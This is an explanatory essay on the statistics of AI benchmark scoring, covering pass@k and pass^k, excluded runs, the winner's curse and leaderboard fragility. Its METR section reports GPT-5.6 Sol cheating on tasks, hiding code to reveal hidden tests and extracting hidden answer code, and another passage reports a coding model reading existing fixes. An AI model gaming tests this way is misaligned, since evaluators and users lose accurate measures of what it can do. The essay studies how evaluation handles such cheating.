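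An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. With six runs on one item, the standard deviation is 16 points for the erratic system's estimated success rate and 37 points for its estimated pass^4. Extrapolating to values of $k$ far beyond the number of runs is even riskier. A system that solves an item 5% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all six runs, just as a system that can never solve it would, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

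### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a test around the difference between these measures and launched it on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 elementary text and image prompts, which form 136 families of four closely related questions. One task, for example, is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the evaluators ran each prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or code. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires success in four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 successes in all.

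Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once, but between 80.5% and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6% on family pass^4.

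Astra's two scores also imply that its failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If it had the same 2.2% chance of failing every prompt, it would succeed on all 16 attempts in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

Astra failed 2.2% of the time, although the subtitle of Faisal's article says that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". The subtitle's figure is Astra's 7.6% shortfall on a measure that requires 16 successes. The remaining 92.4% equals 125.7 of the 136 families, which isn't a whole number, so the 7.6% can't be the share of families with a failure. An estimator that gives families partial credit would explain the fraction. Under the unbiased estimator, one failure in a family's 24 runs reduces its score from 100% to 33%.

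The researchers built each family of questions from a seed question, which they kept only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore measure performance on easy-looking questions that a recent model has got wrong, and are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions in general. The panel had two Gemini models, two Claude models and one GPT model. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this mix may have favoured OpenAI's models, including Astra. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so additions to the test will be selected in a similar way.

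According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The closer comparison is with Astra's 97.8%, not its 92.4%, because the raters did not have to answer 16 times without a mistake. Even so, a person who misreads a picture once might still be more consistent over many attempts than a model.

### When one success is enough

Pass@k suits a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a low mean offers little reassurance. A system that succeeds in 3% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found a 90% probability that even the hardest task in a set of ordinary agent tasks had a success rate of at least 3%, so an agent that could retry until the environment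 reported success would eventually pass every task.

Pass@k assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. A real attacker may learn from each failure and succeed sooner than pass@k predicts. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who would then stop the attacker from making all k attempts. Pass@k can therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger.

Outside safety testing, pass@k is useful when someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can ask for ten programs and keep one that works. Someone who gets four different answers to a medical question usually can't tell which is right, so pass@4 greatly overstates the system's usefulness to them. Milletarì and Kundu also object to the time and computing power that retries use on demanding tasks. Retries do more harm when the attempts have lasting effects,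 as when an airline agent books three wrong flights before the right one.

With enough attempts, a system can score well by luck. A system that guesses at random on four-option questions has a mean of 25%, but its pass@4 is 68% and its pass@16 is 99%. Scoring mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect responses, a system that never succeeds would have a mean of 5% and a pass@10 of 40%. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it is therefore worth having a person read the runs marked as successful.

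Researchers face a similar choice with prompt wordings. For models early in training, which may fail to recognise the task, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean score across several wordings with the maximum. The maximum is closer to what a model can do with the right wording.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Kelly and colleagues argue that people can use models for many automated, urgent or critical tasks only if they are highly confident the model will complete them without failing. Pass^k measures this reliability more directly than the mean does. It also separates strong systems that have similar means. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam spanned about two points on single attempts, but 12 points on family pass^4.

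Pass^4 measures how often a system succeeds on all four attempts at the same item, so it does not give the chance of completing a job made up of four different tasks. If those tasks are drawn at random from the test, the erratic and the consistent system both complete the job with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. The consistent system's pass^4 is higher, at 80%, because repeating one item gives only one chance of drawing a task that the system can never do, while the job gives four.

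The result also depends heavily on $k$. A system that succeeds in 99% of attempts at every item has a pass^4 of 96%, a pass^16 of 85% and a pass^100 of 37%. Kelly and colleagues report a "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Part of any gap comes from the number of successes required, since even a model with a 99% success rate on every prompt would have a gap of about 15 points. Evaluators should therefore choose $k$ to match the intended use, and compare pass^k scores only when $k$ is the same.

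Faults in the test lower pass^k much more than they lower the mean. If the reservation tool in the airline test crashes in one run out of ten, an otherwise perfect agent has a mean of 90% and a pass^4 of 66%. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct responses, a perfect model loses one point on the mean and 15 points on pass^16. This bias increases with $k$.

Pass^k also counts all failures equally. An agent that occasionally asks the customer to try again can have the same score as one that occasionally cancels another customer's reservation. Milletarì and Kundu accept that measures based on success rates cannot replace an assessment of how serious the failures are.

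The "worst" can also mean a system's success rate on its hardest item. A single run per item is useless for estimating this rate, because one failure on any item makes the estimate zero. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* recommends repeated runs for this and for questions such as how many tasks a system solves at more than a required rate. It found that a single run would have made the systems look more reliable than they were on all four of its benchmarks.

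### The mean and its Bayesian alternatives

Most people who give a task to an AI system want it done the first time. Milletarì and Kundu therefore treat single-attempt success as a central measure of practical performance. The mean is the right target for an airline that wants to know what share of customers will get a seat, and for that purpose an erratic system is as good as a consistent one with the same mean. The mean is also easier to estimate, because the observed success rate is unbiased with any number of runs and there is no $k$ to choose.

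However, the mean hides the difference between those two systems. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the number of successes and runs for each item. Readers can then calculate the mean, and also pass@k and pass^k for any $k$ up to the number of runs.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues against using pass@k to rank models, because the rankings are often unstable when each item has only a few runs. One reason is that pass@k shrinks the differences between strong systems. If two systems succeed in 80% and 70% of attempts at every item, their pass@4 scores are 99.8% and 99.2%, so a few lucky runs can reverse their order.

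Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian method instead. It starts with a prior, an assumption about which success rates are plausible before testing, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, five successes in six runs give an estimated success rate of 75%. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability under these assumptions, runs from 42% to 96%. The method reached stable rankings with far fewer runs than pass@k, both in simulations with known success rates and on mathematics competition problems.

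With a uniform prior, however, the Bayesian estimates rank models in the same order as average accuracy does. The method therefore replaces pass@k with a more reliable ranking by mean accuracy. That is an improvement if the evaluator wanted to rank typical performance and used pass@k out of habit. It doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether retries will work, since the erratic and consistent systems have the same mean and would still tie.

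Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k and pass^k. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* points out that an evaluator who has a range of plausible success rates for a question can easily calculate error bars for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The same method works for pass^k. In the example with five successes in six runs, the Bayesian estimate of pass^4 is 38%, between the unbiased 33% and the plug-in 48%. Its 95% credible interval runs from 3% to 86%, so six runs give very little information about how dependable a system is on one item.

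Giving each item its own uniform prior seriously biases the estimate for a whole test. Suppose a system succeeds in all six runs at every item. The estimate of pass^4 for each item is then 64%, so the average for the test is also 64%, even if the test has 10,000 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a hierarchical model instead, which uses the results on all the items to estimate which success rates are common. After thousands of items without a failure, such a model would estimate that this system's success rates are close to 100%. Evaluators who don't want to choose a prior can use Milletarì and Kundu's unbiased estimators, which come with exact variance formulas.

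## What happens when some runs are left out?

The mean, pass@k and pass^k all require a result from every run. But some runs crash, reach a time limit or end in a response that the scoring program cannot read, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. The reservation tool in the airline example crashed regardless of what the agent did, but real crashes are rarely independent of the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that has misunderstood the customer tends to call the tool more often, which gives the tool more chances to crash.

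### The inclusion identity

Suppose there are $N$ runs, and let $x_r$ be the score that run $r$ would have received if it had finished and been scored correctly. Let $I_r$ be 1 if the evaluator includes the run and 0 otherwise. With a bar for an average over all $N$ runs, the mean of the included runs is

$$\bar x_{\text{inc}}=\frac{\sum_r I_r x_r}{\sum_r I_r}=\frac{\overline{Ix}}{\bar I}.$$

The covariance of inclusion and score is $\mathrm{Cov}(I,x)=\overline{Ix}-\bar I\,\bar x$. Subtracting the mean of all runs therefore gives

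$$\bar x_{\text{inc}}-\bar x=\frac{\overline{Ix}-\bar I\,\bar x}{\bar I}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I,x)}{\bar I}.$$

Leaving runs out changes the average score by the covariance of inclusion and score, divided by the inclusion rate. This follows from algebra, so it holds for any set of runs and any reason for excluding them. If the included and excluded runs have the same average score, the covariance is zero and the exclusion doesn't change the average.

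Suppose the airline agent would succeed in 60% of 1,000 runs if none crashed, and crashes end 5% of the runs that would have succeeded and 20% of those that would have failed.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 570 | 320 | 890 |
| Crashed | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| All runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who drops the crashed runs reports 570/890, or 64%. The covariance is 0.57 − 0.89 × 0.60 = 0.036, and dividing it by 0.89 gives the four-point error. More runs would not reduce this error.

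The same error can be written as the share of runs excluded times the gap between the included and the excluded runs:

$$\bar x_{\text{inc}}-\bar x=(1-\bar I)\,(\bar x_{\text{inc}}-\bar x_{\text{exc}}).$$

Here that is 11% × (64% − 27%), since 30 of the 110 crashed runs would have succeeded. The evaluator knows every number in this formula except the 27%.

Many evaluators restart a crashed run instead of dropping it. This helps if crashes depend only on the item. Suppose an agent solves half the items 90% of the time and never crashes on them. It solves the other half 30% of the time, and 40% of its runs on those items crash regardless of how they were going. Pooling the finished runs gives 67.5% instead of 60%, because fewer runs on the hard items finish. Restarting each crashed run until it finishes restores the 60%, and so does averaging within each item before averaging across items.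 Neither method helps in the example with 1,000 runs if every item there is equally hard, because the crashes remove failing runs within each item, so the restarted runs also succeed 64% of the time.

### When a missing run should count as a failure

The alternative is to score every crashed run as 0, which gives 570/1,000, or 57%. That figure is right for an airline whose own tool crashes the way the test's does, but it underestimates performance with a working tool by three percentage points, because 30 of the crashed runs would have succeeded.

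Whether to count an unfinished run as a failure depends on whether the event that ended it belongs to the conditions stated in the target. An agent that fills its disk with temporary files and crashes has failed, because it would do the same when a customer used it. If the run ended because the evaluator's data centre lost power, the result should be treated as missing. When an evaluator can't tell which happened, counting the missing runs as failures causes a smaller error than leaving them out if they would have succeeded less than half as often as the finished runs. This holds in the example, where the missing runs would have succeeded 27% of the time and the finished runs succeeded 64% of the time.

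*Timeouts* work much like crashes. Slow runs usually involve hard items or have gone wrong, so dropping them raises the average. Timeouts should count as failures if the time limit is part of the task, but a timeout caused by a slow server is weak evidence about the model.

*Refusals* affect averages differently depending on the test. On a capability test, dropping refusals gives a higher average than counting them as failures, but counting them as failures treats unwillingness as inability. On a safety test, a refusal is often the correct response, so dropping refusals can make a model look less safe. The effect is tiny when refusals are few. In Messing's safety study, where 94% of the responses were safe, counting the three dropped refusals as safe would have added about a tenth of a point. When testing for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator can avoid deciding how to count refusals by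 using a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI did this for o3 and o4-mini, and the models' system card reports results on simulated network attacks both with and without refusals.

*Unparseable answers* have produced some of the most extreme errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity tests using ten models. One test, which asks for the weakness behind a software vulnerability, leaves unparseable answers out of the average. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so its official score was 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the model under a standardised procedure, with a judge model extracting the answers, it scored 70.9%.

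Neither simple rule gives a score close to that figure. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would make sense if the test were meant to measure how well models follow a format, but Berriche and colleagues checked all eight tests and found none with that aim. The 70.9% also depends on their own choices, and they describe their procedure as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct evaluator. The problem affected other models besides Gemma-4. On a test that asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, nine of the ten models gave some unreadable answers that the official score ignored. Giving those answers the worst possible mark lowered the nine scores by a median of 55.9 points.

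An evaluator can also unknowingly count a missing run as a failure. Another of the audited tests limited responses to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answers. Some letters in those messages happened to match the correct answers, so the model scored 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 tokens brought the score to 81.4%.

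For models before o3-mini, OpenAI gave each model five tries at every problem in the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. The score on a problem was the success rate among tries that produced a non-empty patch (a proposed change to the code). If all five patches were empty, the problem counted as failed. Suppose a model produces a patch in 80% of tries, and 60% of its patches work. A single try then succeeds 48% of the time, but the score under this rule is 60%. That is a fair estimate for a user who automatically tries again after an empty patch, but too high for anyone else. For o3-mini and later models, OpenAI switched harness and averaged four tries, and it says that errors do not significantly affect those results. The old rule raised the older models' scores, so a comparison across the switch may understate the improvement.

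Faulty items can bias an average either way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. For a system that scores 60% on such a test, dropping the broken tasks raises the score to 86% if they all reject correct solutions, and lowers it to 43% if they all accept any solution.

How an evaluator looks for faults therefore matters as much as how many there are. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. Those problems are a sensible place to look for tests that reject correct work, but a search confined to a model's failures will rarely find problems the model passed undeservedly. Deleting only the faulty problems found this way would raise the model's score. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley, looked for both kinds of fault when it revised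 its own software tasks. It removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

*Rule-breaking* is the hardest exclusion to settle. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that its test environment contained the project's later history and that the model had read the existing fixes there. Dropping such runs lowers the reported average, because the scoring program had marked them as successes. Counting them as failures lowers it further, and too far if the model could have solved some of the problems without seeing the fixes. OpenAI (2025) counted such runs as failures when it tested o3 and o4-mini with web access. A second model read each attempt, and OpenAI marked the attempt incorrect if that model flagged it as a suspected case of looking up the answer.

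### Bounds on what the missing runs could change

Without any assumption about the missing runs, an evaluator can still say how far they could move the result. At worst they would all have failed, and at best they would all have succeeded:

$$\bar I\,\bar x_{\text{inc}}\;\le\;\bar x\;\le\;\bar I\,\bar x_{\text{inc}}+(1-\bar I).$$

In the airline example, these bounds are 57% and 68%. If the evaluator assumes the crashed runs would have done no better than the finished ones, the upper bound falls to 64%. For Gemma-4, which gave two readable answers, the bounds are 0.2% and 100%, so the official procedure measured almost nothing.

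For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure. Suppose a model scores 70% on the 477, which is about 334 problems. Its score on the full test would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. This range is 4.6 points wide because 4.6% of the problems are missing. Running the 477 problems again does not narrow it.

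Such omissions are common. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's reported score also used 477 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably and expects a negligible effect. This is probably right, because the typical causes are tests that need network access and clashes between software versions, which have little to do with how hard a bug is to fix. Even if the model in the example could solve only half of the missing problems, its score on the full test would be 69.1%.

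A small effect can still decide a close comparison. If a rival scores 69% on all 500 problems, the model that scored 70% on 477 would fall behind if it solved 11 or fewer of the missing 23. At its usual rate it would solve about 16. Comparing the two models on only the 477 problems that both attempted would remove this uncertainty, but the result would not cover the other 23.

### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

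METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on one exclusion rule. METR measures a system by its *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The system is usually several times faster than the person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

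Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a formal definition. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the system solves a task drawn at random from those that take a person time $t$. If $p$ falls steadily as $t$ grows, the 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)=0.5$. METR estimates the curve by fitting

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t,$$

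which puts the horizon at $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the current test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR starts six runs of each. A horizon can conceal great differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

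The human times also exclude failed attempts. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's value instead. The inclusion identity applies to the logarithms of the attempt times. If the people who fail are mostly those who would have needed longest, leaving them out makes both the tasks and the system's horizon look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because its contractors know less about each task's background than someone doing the same work in their job.

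Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to evaluate. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

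| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same runs. The choice of how to count those runs also changes how models rank, since METR had earlier put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Ordinary uncertainty is much smaller. METR (2026) said in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though wider for the newest models.

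The estimates spread this widely partly because the fitted curve depends on the logarithm of task length. If the log odds of success fall by 0.5 each time tasks double in length, a scoring rule that raises the log odds by 1, such as from a 50% to a 73% success rate, multiplies the horizon by four. The test also has few long tasks to constrain the curve. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. An estimate of 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at nearly seven working weeks, extrapolates far beyond the lengths of the tasks.

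Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why its interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also means assuming that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in those runs as in its honest runs at tasks of similar length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the resulting estimate of its ability is too high.

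Worst-case bounds can also be used when a model cheats in some runs. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower bound on how well the model could have done honestly, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound. The lower bound is more useful, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But it assumes the model would have failed all of those runs without cheating, when it might have succeeded in some.

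Even the lower bound depends on detecting the cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by coding models, reports that METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, and that detection had a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.7%. At those rates, a detector would catch 15 of the 18 and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs. METR has people review the flagged runs, which should clear most of the honest ones. Unflagged cheating still counts as success in the average, whichever of the three rules METR applies. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have led to different estimates for the same model.

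For these reasons, METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A better estimate would need new runs with the loopholes closed, because the old runs, however they are handled, cannot show what the model would have done without the loopholes.

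### Two votes out of 57,477

The METR result turned on many runs, but a ranking can turn on very few. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined historical head-to-head votes from Chatbot Arena. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ at

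$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Huang and colleagues approximated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, because trying every possible set of votes to drop would take far too long. They then dropped the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again. Dropping two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Dropping three changed which models were in the top five. These reversals are certain because the ranking was refitted each time, but the search may miss others.

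Both decisive votes were losses by one GPT-4 version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on the fit. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its estimated strength down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

Huang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the signal is weak and the data are noisy, and they caution against treating a leaderboard's order as a definitive ranking of performance. They recommend that operators run this check before publishing and collect more careful votes on prompts that better separate the models. MT-Bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert voters, was much more robust. Changing its leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Replacing human voters with judge models made no consistent difference.

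Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking; removing two at random would almost certainly not have changed the order. Rankings were also more fragile where the models' scores were closer, so the check partly measures how near the top two are to a tie. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was likewise enough to change the top team. The result is good evidence that the data could not show which of two versions of GPT-4 was better, but it doesn't cast doubt on either one's lead over the model in 43rd place.

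Removing votes because the favourite lost makes inclusion depend on the outcome, and it would raise the scores of strong models throughout the ranking. This is a reason to keep the two votes, even though a judge model rated both as untypical of what users prefer. An operator who wants to filter out careless or malicious voters needs a rule that ignores which model won.

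## How much does reporting the best result inflate the score?

Publishing only the best of several results also selects data by outcome, although it selects whole averages instead of single votes. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of the airline agent's instructions and tests each on its own set of 525 bookings. Every version has a 70% chance of booking the right seat, so each score has a standard error of two percentage points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be 73.1% on average, which is 3.1 points too high. Statisticians use the term *winner's curse* for this tendency of a result chosen for being the highest to overstate the true performance.

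### The expected maximum of noisy scores

Each version is equally likely to score above or below 70%. The highest score can fall below 70% only if all ten do, which happens about once in 1,024 times. The chance that at least one of the ten is more than two points too high is 82%, and the chance that one is more than four points too high is 21%. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

$$E[\text{highest score}]-T=m_K\,s,$$

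where $s$ is the standard error of each score and $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra versions therefore do most of the damage.

Each of the ten scores is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces an upward bias because it favors scores that random error happened to raise. Unlike the bias from a crashing tool, this bias shrinks with more testing because it is proportional to the standard error. Testing each version on four times as many bookings would halve it.

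Real versions differ in quality, and their errors are often related. Let $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviation of the versions' true success rates, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two versions. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the highest score exceeds the true rate of the version that achieved it by an average of

$$m_K\,\frac{s^2(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+s^2(1-\rho)}}.$$

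The table gives this excess in points when each score has a standard error of two points.

| Versions tried | Equally good, unrelated errors | True rates differ by about 2 points ($\sigma_V=2$) | Equally good, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

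Real differences between versions reduce the inflation because more of the winner's lead then comes from being better. In the middle column, the highest of ten scores is 4.4 points above the average version's true rate, and half of that lead is luck.

When all the versions are tested on the same bookings, their errors are correlated. An easy set of bookings raises every score together, so it can't help one version beat another. This shared error still makes the published score uncertain, but picking the best version doesn't turn it into bias.

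Versions that have been tested less than others have more variable scores, so they are more likely to get the highest score. If a developer tests promising ideas on only 50 bookings each and publishes the best result, that score will be inflated by much more than the table shows.

The winner's curse doesn't require anyone to hide results. The leader of a public ranking has the highest of many noisy scores, so its score is on average slightly too high, especially when several systems are close behind. (The best of several attempts can also be a legitimate target, as with pass@k.)

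### Searching for the best prompt

Developers increasingly let a program write a model's instructions by trying many configurations and keeping the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two issues. One is which configuration scored highest on the questions used in the search. The other is how well the system would perform on new questions if the developer ran the same search and deployed the configuration it returned. The two differ only when there is a search.

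In their simulations, every configuration had a true success rate of 59.6% on a test of 500 questions. The best of three configurations scored 1.5 points too high on average, the best of ten 3.1 points and the best of fifty 4.0 points. The formula gives 3.4 points for ten configurations and 4.9 for fifty if the errors are unrelated. The simulated excess was probably lower because all the configurations answered the same questions.

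The same inflation can decide a comparison between systems. Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems, always reporting the best of three configurations for the first. The second came out ahead 48% of the time when they reported its best of three, 76% with ten, and 94% with fifty. As the number of configurations rose from one to fifty, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 95.7% to 49.3%. The intervals were wide enough but centred too high, and at fifty configurations every interval that missed the true value was above it.

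The proposed correction, called SIREN, separates the questions that choose a configuration from the questions that score it. It starts when the search is over and the developer has fixed a shortlist of configurations. The evaluator takes questions that the search did not use and divides them at random into two halves. Scores on the first half determine how much weight each configuration gets, and scores on the second half go into the reported average. The evaluator repeats this with $R$ random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results:

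$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,T_{rk},\qquad q_{rk}=\frac{e^{S_{rk}}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{S_{r\ell}}}.$$

Here $S_{rk}$ and $T_{rk}$ are the scores of configuration $k$ on the first and second halves in division $r$, as fractions between 0 and 1. A configuration that was lucky on the first half gets more weight, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second half.

The method spreads its weight across configurations because picking a single winner makes the uncertainty hard to calculate. When two configurations are close, the winner changes from one division to the next, and the usual formula misses this source of variation. In simulations, 95% intervals for a method that picked one winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With the smooth weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. The method calculates these intervals by estimating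 how each question affects the result through both the weights and the reported scores, without running the search again.

Zhang and colleagues then applied both ways of reporting to eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used random search and DSPy, a program that optimises prompts automatically. Each search had one of four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which makes 44 cases for each combination of subject and search method. The table gives the average difference from a common reference value and the number of cases in which each way of reporting correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default configuration.

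| Subject and search method | Winner's score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Winner correct about tuning | SIREN correct about tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

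The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default configuration. After a DSPy search with 1.5 million tokens, the reference value was slightly lower, at 19.3%, but the best configuration scored 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points.

These differences overstate the winner's curse, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The reference is the value of the weighted rule, which weights configurations nearly equally. A configuration that scores 35% gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist. A developer who deploys the best configuration may well do better than that average, so part of the gap is a real advantage.

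When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the expected performance of its own rule, the winner's score was 0.22 points too high on average. SIREN had a typical error of 0.24 points, and both methods were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the one-to-three-point gap therefore comes from the difference between the two reporting rules.

The figure of 0.22 is probably too low, though. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues drew repeated samples from the observed scores and treated the full set as the truth, so a configuration that happened to suit those questions kept its advantage in both the samples and the full set.

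Similarly, SIREN's closeness to the reference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference comes from the same splitting procedure, repeated 100,000 times on the same scores. Agreement within 0.2 points shows that ten divisions are nearly as good as 100,000, but it is little evidence of performance on new questions.

Two smaller experiments with the model Qwen3-8B tested that directly. In one, Zhang and colleagues held back a fifth of the 1,101 law questions at a time and reran the whole search on questions from the rest, for 20 searches in all. SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points higher than the same weighted rule's score on the held-back questions. In the other, with a separate set of 200 questions, the estimate was 0.23 points too high. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

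### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Readers of a public ranking may see only the scores that companies decide to publish, whereas a developer who tunes a prompt can see every score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels without having to publish all the results. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

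In a test of this effect, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. On this scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes, and 100 points about 64%. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is what chance would produce. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, so its standard error was about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. A company that published the higher of the two scores would gain six points on average without improving the model. The gap of 38 points between the two different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

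Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of versions, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the results inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points for twenty.

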